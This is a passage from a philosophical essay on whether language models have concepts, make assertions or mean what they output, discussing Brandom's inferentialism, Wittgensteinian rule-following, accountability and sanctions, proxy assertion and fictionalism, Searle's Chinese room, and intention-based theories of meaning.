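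Tools let a language model make something like language-exit moves. A model connected to a robot arm can go from "the red ball is on the left" to a command that moves the arm to the left. Tools can also expose more of the model's mistakes. If the model outputs "the file is in this folder" and then runs a command to open the file, the computer may return an error. The model can then revise its claim without waiting for a user to object.

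So a strong inferentialist who doubted that text-only models had the concept *red*, solely because they had no links to perception and action, has less reason to doubt that these systems have it. Harnad asked for symbols connected to an ability to recognise things, and a model that can sort pictures of horses and zebras has at least some of that ability. A picture reaches the model as a list of numbers, but that format alone can't prevent the signal from being about what the picture shows. Light reaches Ann's brain as electrical activity in her optic nerve, and that activity can still be about a ball.

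The strong inferentialist does have to say whether a model keeps the concept *red* after somebody switches off its camera. Presumably it does, since a person who loses their sight keeps the concept. Now suppose a text-only model behaves in exactly the same way in every typed conversation. If only the first model has the concept, the difference lies in its history or in what it could do with a camera, and no typed conversation would reveal it. A hyper-inferentialist avoids this awkward result by saying that both models have the concept.

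In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2025) argues that disputes like this conflate different dimensions of meaning, and extends the philosopher Huw Price's distinction between e-representation and i-representation to language models. A state e-represents something if it varies with that thing, as a fuel gauge varies with the level in the tank. It i-represents something if it has the right role in a system of inferences. A text-only model could be a fairly good candidate for i-representing red things even if the case that it e-represents them is only indirect. Adding a camera strengthens the case for e-representation but may do little for i-representation. People normally do both when they look at a tomato and call it red, which may be why the two are so easy to confuse.

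Better contact with the world also won't, by itself, make a model's claims dependable. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, points out that a model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable propositions, and draws on Brandom to shift the discussion to assertion, commitment and accountability. A model with a camera might pick out the right ball and call it red, then call it orange when the user asks again. A better camera might not fix that. The user needs the model to stand by its first answer or give a reason for changing it.

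## The case that models follow patterns but are not bound by norms

If Ann calls a mushroom a chanterelle and it turns out to be poisonous, Ben can ask her why she was so sure, and if she has no good answer he will be slower to take her word next time. A user can also ask a language model why it gave a wrong answer, and the model will usually output an apology and a correction. Some inferentialists think that only Ann has anything to answer for. They can accept that a model produces good inferences about mushrooms, perhaps better ones than Ann's, and still deny that it makes any claims about them. Their argument is roughly this:

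1. What a claim means depends on what anyone who makes it ought to infer and may infer, whatever they actually infer.
2. Only someone answerable for a claim is subject to these norms.
3. A language model conforms to patterns of good inference, but it is not answerable for its outputs.
4. So a language model makes no claims, and its outputs express no concepts of its own.

More accurate models would not refute this argument, because its third premise isn't about accuracy. Adding a camera would not refute it either, because a camera can connect a model to a mushroom without giving the model the accountability that Poibeau emphasises.

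### Rules and regularities

Brandom thinks a pattern of good inferences isn't enough, for a reason he takes from Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. Suppose a teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8 on the board and tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 34. What makes that a mistake?

Explicit rules can't be the source of all correctness, because people can apply a rule wrongly. Brandom calls the opposing view, that correctness always comes from an explicit rule, regulism. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who is told to "add 2" and continues the series correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, sincerely believing that he is going on as before. We would naturally say that he broke the rule. The teacher could give him a second rule, that "add 2" means the same after 1000 as it did earlier, but he could misapply that one too, because he thinks that writing 1004 *is* doing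 the same. If applying a rule correctly always required another rule, nobody could ever apply one correctly. Carroll's tortoise raised a similar problem by demanding a new premise for every inference.

Regularism avoids the regress by doing without explicit rules. On this view, to act correctly is just to conform to a regularity in what people do. The difficulty is that any finite series fits many regularities. If *n* is the position in the series, then 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the formula 2*n*, but it also fits

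2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4).

The added part is zero for the first four numbers and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 for the fifth, so the formula gives 10 + 24 = 34. The pupil has followed a regularity perfectly, but not the one his teacher had in mind. Dividing the added part by 24 would make the fifth number 11, and other multipliers could produce any number. More examples on the board would rule out these formulas but leave infinitely many others. Whatever the pupil writes will fit some regularity, so a theory based only on regularities gives no grounds for calling his answer a mistake.

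A regularist might say that the pupil is normally disposed to write 10 and wrote 34 only because he was tired. But he is also disposed to write 34 when tired, and we can dismiss that disposition as interference only if we already have an idea of what he should have written.

In Brandom's view, norms start out implicit in practice, as people treat what others do as right or wrong before they have words for any rule. For example, a teacher shakes her head at a pupil's wrong answer, and the pupil tries again.

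Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, connects the first mistake with classical AI and its hand-written rules. Nobody writes such rules for a language model, so it invites the second mistake instead. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, endorses that article's view that models show only "regularistic adherence" to patterns of inference. On this view, a model's answers can match a competent speaker's even though the model follows none of the speaker's rules.

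The number-series problem applies to networks too. A network's weights determine how it would respond to any text it can take in, including the next line of the series, but not whether that response is correct. If the weights lead it to output 34, we can't use those same weights to show that 34 is wrong.

A complete map of the pupil's brain might likewise let us predict that he will write 34, but it wouldn't show that he ought to write 10. *Asymmetric Communication* draws on Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, on which no fact about an isolated system settles what counts as continuing correctly. So the rule-following argument can't distinguish machines from people by itself. It shows that regularities aren't enough to establish norms for people or machines, and critics of machines still have to say what people have in addition.

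Sambrotta says that people respond to norms of inference, while models respond to statistical norms about which tokens occur together. This fits the first stage of training quite well. But the people who later rank a model's answers aren't judging which words usually go together, and they may well prefer an answer because it is true or better reasoned.

### What a model might lack

The mildest criticism is that language models are only tools. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied Brandom's standard to an answer from Anthropic's model Claude and concluded that current models' explanations are tools within our space of reasons, "not yet unambiguous participants in it". Marchettoni, by contrast, denies that a network's complexity keeps it out of that space. But calling something a tool doesn't explain what it lacks, since the word also applies to a thermometer, which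 is obviously not a speaker.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, offer a moral explanation. On Brandom's account, an assertion is an act for which the speaker is responsible. Sparrow and Flenady argue that only moral agents can have such responsibility and that machines aren't moral agents, so machines can't assert anything or give testimony. People do rely on machines, but Sparrow and Flenady think that someone has usually vouched for the machine first. A doctor who trusts a scanner is really trusting the people who tested it. If nobody vouches for a machine, its outputs are worthless as evidence, and if someone does, that person may have to answer for outputs they couldn't check. Sparrow and Flenady call this the testimony gap.

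They compare a machine's outputs to the squawks of Brandom's parrot, but the comparison works less well for language models. Someone who knew no English could learn that a certain squawk goes with red things just by noticing when the parrot makes it. Nobody could learn this way what to expect from a model's answer about drainage in a particular garden, because the model may never have printed that answer before. The user has to understand the answer to rely on it, so she is using its content and not only the fact that the model printed it. That still doesn't make the model answerable, since the answer might get all its content from English.

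Sparrow and Flenady's preferred reason for denying that machines are moral agents concerns remorse. We distinguish remorse from mere irritation by people's faces, voices and movements, and they ask what it would mean for something that looked like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. They admit that this reason is controversial, but say their argument would work equally well with any other reason for denying machines moral agency.

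The claim that assertion requires moral agency is more doubtful. On Brandom's account, a speaker who fails to defend a claim loses only the claim's authority, which is much milder than blame or punishment. A speaker doesn't seem to need a capacity for remorse to lose someone's trust about mushrooms, for example.

Sparrow and Flenady also argue that understanding a claim involves knowing how to act on it. Brandom describes a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire but doesn't grasp what he has said, because he has no idea that he should get out. Similarly, Sparrow and Flenady say, ChatGPT can output that red things aren't green, but it can't stop at a red light. Software that drives a car can, so this is a limitation of a chat window rather than of machines in general. They can still reply that nobody could hold the software responsible for failing to stop, but this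 is their argument about moral agency again.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) proposes a different moral requirement, based on Paul Grice's theory of conversation rather than on Brandom. Cooperative speakers have what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Such respect calls for respect in return, because someone who benefits from another person's efforts in a shared activity without making any is "mooching". If language models had discursive respect for us, we would owe it to them. Almotahari thinks we don't owe it to them, and concludes that they lack it and therefore can't make assertions, which depend on the ability to cooperate in this way.

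But developers train models to work out what users want and answer accordingly, which sounds a lot like the disposition that Almotahari describes. Almotahari can reply that if this were real respect, we would have duties to the models. That reply assumes we have no such duties, and anyone unsure about that will find the assumption as doubtful as the conclusion.

### Feedback and correction

Babies, like language models, aren't answerable for what they say. Babies become answerable partly because adults correct them, and developers correct language models too. The journal *Nature* and two publication ethics bodies opposed listing ChatGPT as an author, reasoning that even if it could make a scientific contribution, it couldn't take responsibility for one. In a 2023 paper, Sambrotta argues that contribution and responsibility can't be separated in this way, because a system must follow inferential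 rules to use language. It can learn to follow them only if others sanction its mistakes, which means holding it responsible.

Feedback training looks like a way of sanctioning mistakes, but it gives the model no reasons. If people keep preferring answers that call whales mammals, an optimisation procedure changes the network's weights so that it becomes less likely to call them fish. The people ranking the answers aren't talking to the model. By contrast, when a father hears his daughter call a whale a fish, he tells her that she is wrong, and she can ask why. He treats her as having said something that she now has to take back, and next week she may correct her brother. Sambrotta's commentary makes the similar point that treating a remark as wrong, in the relevant sense, means taking the speaker to have undertaken a commitment, and not merely classifying the remark.

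A user can, however, tell a model during a conversation that it has made a mistake and explain why, and the model can revise its answer or defend it. But this correction usually leaves the weights unchanged, so the next user may get the same mistake. The corrections that do change the weights usually come as rankings or scores, without an explanation. When the father explains about whales, he gives his daughter a reason and also changes what she will say next month. This difference between models and children need not be permanent, because developers could train a model on conversations in which users explain its mistakes.

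A more stubborn objection is that correction doesn't matter to the model. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that a system can make assertions only if the agents it interacts with can sanction it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that this involves three conditions:

1. Listeners keep track of how credible the system is.
2. The system is sensitive to the fact that they do.
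3. Losing credibility is bad for the system.

Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots meet the first condition and some may meet the second, because feedback training shapes them in response to people's judgements of their credibility. They don't think current chatbots meet the third, which would probably require consciousness or caring about something. To show why the third condition matters, they describe a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, but it would be odd to say that it asserts anything.

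The example is persuasive, but the thermometer lacks other things besides interests. It can't give a reason for its reading, or withdraw it on learning that somebody was holding a match under the bulb. If it could do both, it would be much less obvious that it also needs to mind being wrong.

Brandom's discussion of sanctions in *Making It Explicit* helps the model's defenders. He imagines a community whose members may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from the right kind of tree. The community might beat offenders with sticks, or it might bar them from the weekly festival. The second sanction changes what offenders are entitled to do, whether or not they mind missing the festival. Similarly, a hospital could withdraw a model's permission to draft letters to patients after several bad mistakes, and the model would lose an entitlement without suffering.

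A critic can answer that the hospital could also stop using a faulty scanner, and nobody would say the scanner had lost an entitlement. The hospital's decision is a sanction against the model only if the model had some standing to lose.

### Could treating a model as committed make it so?

Schlangen (2025), in a lecture on dialogue, quotes Brandom's remark that normative statuses are "creatures of the practical attitudes of the members of a linguistic community". This suggests that people could easily give a model such a status by treating it as committed to what it outputs. People make someone captain of a team by deferring to her, and whether she is captain doesn't depend on what is in her brain. Parents also treat toddlers as meaning more than they could defend, and this probably helps the toddlers come to mean it.

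*Asymmetric Communication* presents this sort of standing as a position in a practice, not an ability that a test could detect. It describes three asymmetries between people and language models: only people enforce standards of correctness, only people are accountable for what follows, and a model's output counts for something only if people take it up. On this account, greater capability would not change any of these asymmetries. Even conventions that groups of models settle on become norms only if people take them up at some stage.

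Better test scores wouldn't by themselves give a model standing. But if people confer standing, they could in principle confer it on something new. *Asymmetric Communication* leaves open whether future institutions might do this for artificial systems, so its three asymmetries describe present arrangements rather than permanent limits.

Still, a one-sided change of attitude wouldn't be enough. A family may treat a Ouija board as a speaker for years without making it one. Following Brandom's later work on Hegel, Sparrow and Flenady explain that recognition has to be mutual. Someone has the status of a good chess player only if people whose judgement about chess she recognises also recognise her as a good player. Likewise, a speaker has to let others assess what she says and hold them to what they say, and a Ouija board does neither.

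A language model does things that at least resemble both. It can point out that a user's third message contradicts the first, and it can withdraw a claim when the user shows that it is false. If a critic dismisses this as mere pattern, we can ask why the daughter's first attempts to correct her brother are anything more. The number series doesn't support the critic's objection, because it showed only that regularities aren't enough, and both the model and the daughter have more than regularities if others treat their moves as right or wrong.

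The critic has a stronger argument in what happens after the conversation. "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment," Schlangen says, and the consequences he has in mind range from mild annoyance to the loss of status or freedom. When the girl is wrong about whales, her brother remembers it, and she may check more carefully before correcting him again. People don't generally treat language models this way. If a chatbot gives a customer wrong information about refunds, she may argue with it, but she will want her money from the company.

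The strongest form of the case against current models seems to be that people don't in fact give them the standing that Brandom's account requires. This claim doesn't depend on what networks could never do, so it could stop being true if people changed how they dealt with models and the models behaved as that standing requires.

### Who would have to answer

Even people who wanted to hold a model to its claims would have to decide what to hold responsible. Suppose a user sends a model a photograph of an orange mushroom on Monday, and the model identifies it as a chanterelle. On Tuesday she sends the same photograph in a new conversation, and the model identifies it as a jack-o'-lantern. It is unclear whether anyone has contradicted themselves.

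The weights are an obvious candidate for what holds the commitments, since the same weights produced both answers. But they also produce answers in a huge number of other conversations, often at the same time. Some users ask for a speech in favour of a motion, and others ask for a speech against it. If we kept one scorecard for the weights and counted every output as a claim, they would be committed to almost everything, including many contradictory claims, and so would be entitled to very little of it.

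Keeping score is much easier within a single conversation, where the user can challenge an answer, the model can defend or withdraw it, and the text records the exchange. If each conversation is a separate speaker, then conflicting answers on Monday and Tuesday are a disagreement between two speakers. But Monday's speaker can answer for its mistake only if the user reopens that conversation, and it carries no loss of reputation into the next one.

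Perhaps the speaker is the character that the model plays, an assistant whose name and manner stay much the same across conversations. People already keep score on such characters, for instance when a lawyer says that one assistant is careful about case law and another isn't. We can also distinguish the assistant's own claims from those it makes in a role. If a user asks it to play a pirate, the pirate's boasts don't commit the assistant to owning a ship. We make the same distinction for an actor, but an actor is a person who can answer for what she says offstage. The assistant is itself a character, so it is hard to say who would answer for its own claims.

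The company that runs the model can face consequences, because people can sue it and stop buying its products. But nobody at the company has considered the user's mushroom, and it would be strange to say that the company asserted both answers. A company can be liable without having asserted anything, as when a firm that sells a defective ladder owes compensation to someone who falls off it, even though it never said anything false about the ladder.

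The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that when a system such as ChatGPT outputs text, nobody is communicating, or at least nobody with free speech rights under the US First Amendment. A lawyer trying to identify the speaker therefore faces much the same difficulty as a scorekeeper. But Salib's argument concerns constitutional protection, so it doesn't settle whether the text means anything.

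A person who gives reasons normally also faces the consequences if they are bad. When a language model produces reasons in a conversation, the consequences fall on a company instead. A speaker can still make an assertion when someone else bears the consequences, as when a press officer explains a policy for which the ministry takes the blame. But the press officer is already a speaker in her own right, and the ministry she speaks for has a policy.

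### Assertion, or something like it

Philosophers have proposed four main ways to describe what happens when a chatbot outputs a sentence such as "this is a chanterelle". They differ over who has made a false assertion if the mushroom turns out to be something else:

| Description of the output | Who has made a false assertion? |
|---|---|
| Assertion | The chatbot |
| Proxy assertion | The person or company that the chatbot speaks for |
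| Proto-assertion | Nobody, quite, though the chatbot has done something close to asserting |
| Make-believe | Nobody, though the user plays along as if somebody had |

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take the first description seriously. Developers train chatbots to be informative, and people use them largely because they often are. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words, since researchers complain of "hallucination" when a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact but not when it writes a false sentence in a short story. Finally, chatbots explain, defend and retract their claims, much as people do when they assert things.

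Butlin and Viebahn accept part of this case. They argue that a network trained only to predict text doesn't have the function of describing the world, but that one also trained for correctness may. They think even the second kind of network can't make assertions, because nobody can sanction it. Williams and Bayne discuss three further objections: that chatbots don't understand their outputs, that they lack beliefs and intentions, and that they don't form the right thoughts about what their listeners think.

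Defenders of machine assertion sometimes compare a human airport announcer with a computer that makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker. Almotahari quotes their argument that passengers learn the same thing in the same way from both, so if one announcement is an assertion, the other must be too. But even if both are assertions, the computer's announcement may be the airline's assertion rather than the computer's own. If the computer announces the wrong gate, passengers will reasonably complain that the airline told them to go there.

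This suggests that some machine outputs are proxy assertions. The philosopher Philip Nickel, who first proposed this view, compares a machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to a shop to ask for a bag of flour on his behalf. The comparison works well when a shop uses a chatbot to state its own refund policy, but badly for the mushroom, because nobody sent the chatbot to say that it was a chanterelle. As Williams and Bayne point out, a proxy normally has a clear principal, someone it speaks for.

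Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots proto-assertors. They start from how children learn to assert, and argue that there must be a category between making noises and making full assertions. Sambrotta objects that a toddler has an incomplete grasp of inferential norms, whereas a chatbot responds to a different type of norm, the statistical. That contrast is difficult to maintain once people have corrected the chatbot for bad reasoning. A better objection is that adults speak to toddlers as future members of the conversation, and toddlers usually become full members, but a chatbot may remain a proto-assertor until its company replaces it.

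Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that people who talk with chatbots are engaging in make-believe. This doesn't mean they are deluded, and make-believe can convey real information. Someone who says that Lecce is in the heel of the Italian boot is treating Italy as a boot, but a listener can use the remark to find Lecce on a map. Sambrotta likes this approach because it explains how chatbots can be so useful and speaker-like without being speakers. Sambrotta also suggests the name "degenerate speech acts" for chatbots' outputs, which have the form of assertions although nobody takes on the commitments of an assertion.

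Make-believe fits a user who jokes with a chatbot better than one who fries the mushroom because of its answer, since she isn't pretending to trust it. Mallory's view can allow for this, because people also act on what they learn from the remark about the boot. But we can give the town's location without mentioning the boot, whereas a user who stops pretending that somebody answered her needs some other reason to believe the sentence. She might say that the model's sentences about mushrooms are usually true. Almotahari suggests that a model may be like a reliable clock, from which we can learn the time although it doesn't tell us anything in the way a person does. But the model's output is in English, and the user needs to know what the words mean before she can use them to decide whether to eat the mushroom.

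## The case that machine symbols mean something only to us

Inferentialists disagree about whether models make claims, but they agree that a claim is a move in a practice of reasoning. Other philosophers reject this view. They think meaning has to come before reasoning, and that it comes from the brain, a speaker's intentions, or having something at stake. If any of them is right, a machine could get every inference right and its symbols would still mean something only to the people who read them.

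### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the example of a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate it, the program answers that he didn't, although the story never mentions this. Brandom would call that a material inference, and it is defeasible, since the man might have taken a few bites before leaving.

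Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which shapes to hand back when people outside hand him other shapes. He doesn't know that those people call their shapes "stories" and "questions" and his "answers". If the rules are good enough, nobody can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. He concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't understand the stories either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

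The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out a version that Searle published in 1990. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have contents, so they have a semantics.
3. Syntax is not enough by itself for semantics.
4. So running a program is not enough by itself for having a mind.

Searle uses the room to support the claim that syntax isn't enough. He adds that brains cause minds, and infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. In his view, intentionality is biological and probably depends on the chemistry of the brain, much as photosynthesis depends on the chemistry of leaves. He therefore doesn't expect a computer simulation of a brain to produce intentionality, just as nobody expects a simulation of photosynthesis to make sugar.

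If the four-step argument is sound, it shows that nothing has a mind *solely* because it runs the right program, which is less than people often take it to prove. Searle thinks that machines can think, because he counts human beings as machines, and he allows that Martians with a different chemistry might think too. His conclusion would still count against functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes as the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever stuff plays those roles. But someone who thinks that a language model's outputs have meaning could accept the conclusion and say that the meaning comes from the program together with the model's history and its interactions with people.

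On a trivial reading, the claim about causal powers means that whatever produces a mind must have the power to do so, just as whatever boils water, whether a gas ring or a microwave, must have the power to boil it. On an ambitious reading, it means that only something very like a brain can produce a mind. Searle's premises don't support the ambitious reading, and he himself says that it is an empirical question which other chemistries would work.

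### Does anything in the room understand?

Some AI researchers replied to Searle that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and the whole system does understand. Searle answered this "systems reply" by imagining that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head, outside the room. The man now contains the entire system and still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either.

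That conclusion doesn't follow, because a part of a man can have properties that the man lacks. His liver, for example, weighs about a kilo and a half, far less than he does. Searle finds it absurd to suppose that the man contains a subsystem that understands Chinese. He says the man's English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". But this describes what the *man* knows about the symbols, and everyone agrees that he knows nothing more. Still, Searle is right that his critics have little reason to credit the system with understanding except that its answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

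Searle also objects that the systems reply would make minds far too common. A stomach takes in food, transforms it and passes it on, so at some level of description it processes information, yet nobody thinks that stomachs understand anything. An inferentialist can answer this objection more easily than the functionalists Searle was arguing with, because nothing a stomach does serves as a reason for anything else or rules anything out. People outside the room, by contrast, can ask why the man in the story didn't eat his hamburger and get a reason in reply.

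An inferentialist can also agree with Searle that the man in the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. If somebody passed him a note in Chinese saying that lunch was ready, he would hand back a polite answer without knowing that he could go and eat. Nothing he writes in Chinese affects what he does or what he would say in English, so it would be odd to treat him as committed to any of it.

Other researchers proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands back move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Searle adds that anyone who makes this "robot reply" has conceded that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. Long-armed inferentialists can accept that, since their account has always included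 perception and action. The man's ignorance is also poor evidence about whether the robot understands. People can see even though no cell in their visual cortex knows that its signals began at the eye.

Searle's closest comparison with real brains is a program that copies the firing of every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines a man carrying out the program by turning valves in a set of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse. When the man has turned the right valves, an answer in Chinese comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce only the formal pattern of the brain's activity, not its power to produce thought.

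Suppose we describe a real Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. Each cell receives chemical signals and either fires or doesn't. No cell understands Chinese, and a complete record of the firings wouldn't mention hamburgers. If finding no understanding in the parts showed that there was none in the whole, Chinese speakers wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle avoids this conclusion by taking it as known that brains cause minds. That is reasonable, but it means he distinguishes brains from pipes by what we already know about brains, not by anything we see inside either. We therefore can't use the thought experiment to determine what else can cause minds.

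Paul and Patricia Churchland made a related criticism in 1990. They replaced the lone man with many people working in parallel, each doing a tiny part of the job as a neuron does, and argued that we shouldn't expect any one of them to understand the conversation. Searle answered with a gymnasium full of English speakers who jointly produce perfect Chinese, and said it was obvious that they understood none of it, individually or collectively. A language model is more like the gymnasium than the room because it has a huge number of simple units. But it is no easier to settle whether the gymnasium as a whole understands Chinese than whether the room does.

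### Whose meaning comes first?

Some critics point out that the symbols in the room aren't meaningless, because they are Chinese. Searle agrees that they mean something to the people outside, but says that this is only derived intentionality. He thinks understanding requires original intentionality, which he calls intrinsic and identifies with conscious thought. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who rejects his link between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness. Simonelli holds a view of this kind, that models are sapient but not sentient.

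In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that ChatGPT has a mind, Cappelen and Dever (2025) doubt that human thoughts meet Searle's standard. They describe Alex, who thinks that quarks come in three colours. She could think this only after learning some of the language of physics, so her thought seems to get its content from words that already had meaning. Even her perceptions may owe their content to natural selection, which worked on her ancestors and not on her. If we call Alex's thoughts derived, then derived intentionality is enough for thinking. If we call them intrinsic despite this history, it is hard to see why a model's history should count against it.

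Brandom reverses Searle's order of explanation. In *Making It Explicit*, he argues that original intentionality belongs first to a community, whose members give their claims content by how they treat one another's claims, without needing an outside interpreter. An individual speaker's intentionality is derivative, but its source is other members of the same community. When Ann calls a mushroom a chanterelle, what she commits herself to depends on how people who know mushrooms use the word, most of whom she has never met.

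If Brandom is right, we can't disqualify a machine just because its words depend on other speakers for their meaning, since Ann's do too. But Ann also helps sustain the practice her words depend on. She challenges people, backs down when they are right, and teaches her children what a chanterelle is. A printed field guide depends on the same practice but does none of this. So on Brandom's view, whether a machine has intentionality in the same way Ann does depends on whether it is more like her or more like the field guide.

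Searle could object that things without thoughts can't give each other thoughts by paying attention to each other. Brandom would answer that the earliest attitudes are practical, such as refusing to rely on somebody's word. Some people doubt that such refusals could amount to treating a claim as *wrong* unless the people involved already had thoughts. Brandom's view does deal easily with a brain described neuron by neuron. Just as a chemist wouldn't expect to find a banknote's value in its ink, he wouldn't expect to find meaning in that description.

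### Meaning what one says

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, put the source of meaning in the speaker's intentions. Their argument has two premises:

1. What someone produces has a literal meaning only if they have suitable intentions and beliefs about it.
2. Language models don't have such intentions and beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

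To support the first premise, they describe a woman called Sita who sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and naturally takes her to be talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false, which suggests that her own intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though nobody else recognised it. They argue more generally that a word is a sound or a shape that infinitely many possible languages could use in different ways, so something about the speaker has to connect it with the conventions of one of them. If Sita says that there is something in the boot, for example, it depends on her whether she is speaking British English, and means the back of a car, or Canadian English, and means footwear.

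Sita doesn't have to plan this consciously. She has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and she intends the animal in the sense that her thought about an animal led her to speak.

An inferentialist can accept the judgement about Sita and explain it differently. If someone asked Sita what to do, she would suggest opening the window gently so that the bat could fly off, and she would be astonished to hear that it belonged to the school team. The consequences she accepts show which claim she made. On this explanation, her intention consists largely in her readiness to make such inferences, rather than being something that comes before them and gives them their subject. A chatbot that talks about bats can usually make similar inferences.

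Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit intentions. Text reaches the network as tokens that often aren't meaningful units, and "bat" gets the same vector whether the writer meant the animal or the club. The same type of network can process brain scans, and nothing in it marks the data as words when it processes text. Training rewards the network only for predicting tokens. The network also picks each token partly at random, whereas Sita chooses among words that would all express what she believes.

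The claim about vectors is true only of the network's first step, since a transformer then adjusts each word's vector to its context. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, cites work by Ian Tenney and colleagues, who found that the vectors in an early language model, BERT, carried information about which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that even if the vector for "bat" differs between the animal and the equipment, it still isn't a concept of an animal, but then they can't use the single initial vector as evidence that the concept is missing. The point about randomness is weaker still, because an engineer can make a model always choose the most probable token, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye presumably don't think that this would make its outputs meaningful.

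Hattiangadi and Schoubye contrast Sita with a model answering the same question about how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. Sita knows which places the names refer to, remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street, and says so because she wants to help. The model, they say, only calculates one likely token after another. But they describe Sita in terms of what she believes and wants, and the model in terms of its machinery. A neuron-by-neuron description of Sita would mention ions crossing membranes, cells firing and throat muscles moving, but not the F train. That description wouldn't show that she has no intentions, so a description of the model's arithmetic can't show that the model has none. To make the contrast fair, they would need to show that no state of the network plays the role that Sita's belief about the F train plays in her.

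#### Deference and conceptual role

Perhaps a model doesn't need intentions of its own because it can rely on the community's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye take this suggestion from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. A student called Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Gödel actually proved it, and although Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, she has clearly said something false about him. She can refer to Peano because she got the name from people who used it for him, and a language model got the name from such people too.

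Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about Lucy but think she has an intention the model lacks. They follow Saul Kripke, who held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as before. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to talk about the emperor. They also doubt that a word's history could settle every case. In an earlier book, Cappelen and Dever suggested that a name used by a system refers to the dominant source of the information the system received with that name. On that view, if the boxer Muhammad Ali were the dominant source for "Muhammad", a chatbot telling another man named Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer.

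They add a more general argument about an imaginary community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the text it produced had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on it would have the same weights and give the same answers. So, they argue, meaning makes no difference to what a model produces. But if the speakers of English* made all the same inferences as we do and objected to the same combinations of claims, then for an inferentialist the only difference in meaning left could be in what their words were connected to outside the text. Brains alone don't determine that either. Since the 1970s, philosophers who follow Hilary Putnam have argued that two people could be alike cell for cell and still refer to different things, because they lived in different surroundings.

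Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that conceptual role could give a model's symbols meaning. They grant, for the sake of argument, that "and" gets its meaning from the rules for using it and that models obey those rules. But an AND gate in a circuit has the same structure, since it switches on exactly when both inputs are on, and it doesn't mean "and". The rules give "and" its meaning only if the sentences it joins are already true or false, and they argue that the sentences in a model's output are neither.

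That is a good objection to anyone who starts with logical words, but Brandom starts with the sentences they connect. The step from "it was burned to a crisp" to "he didn't eat it" doesn't depend on the structure of "and", and an electrical panel contains nothing like that step. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that even a richer structure can be interpreted in more than one way. But that is a problem for any theory that explains meaning by inferential role, even when it is applied to what Sita means.

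If Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is sound, the outputs of current models have no literal meaning. The outputs could still be useful, and the argument doesn't rule out that some machine could mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that we give the outputs an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced them, as we might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence. We can learn a great deal this way, because we usually pick the interpretation that makes the output most informative.

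### Words with a history

Grindrod thinks that people who ask whether models mean anything often use theories of how thoughts come to be about something, when they should use theories of how words do. Grindrod agrees that learning to predict text probably doesn't give a network thoughts about the world, but argues that its outputs are words, and that at least two of our best theories of words count them as meaningful.

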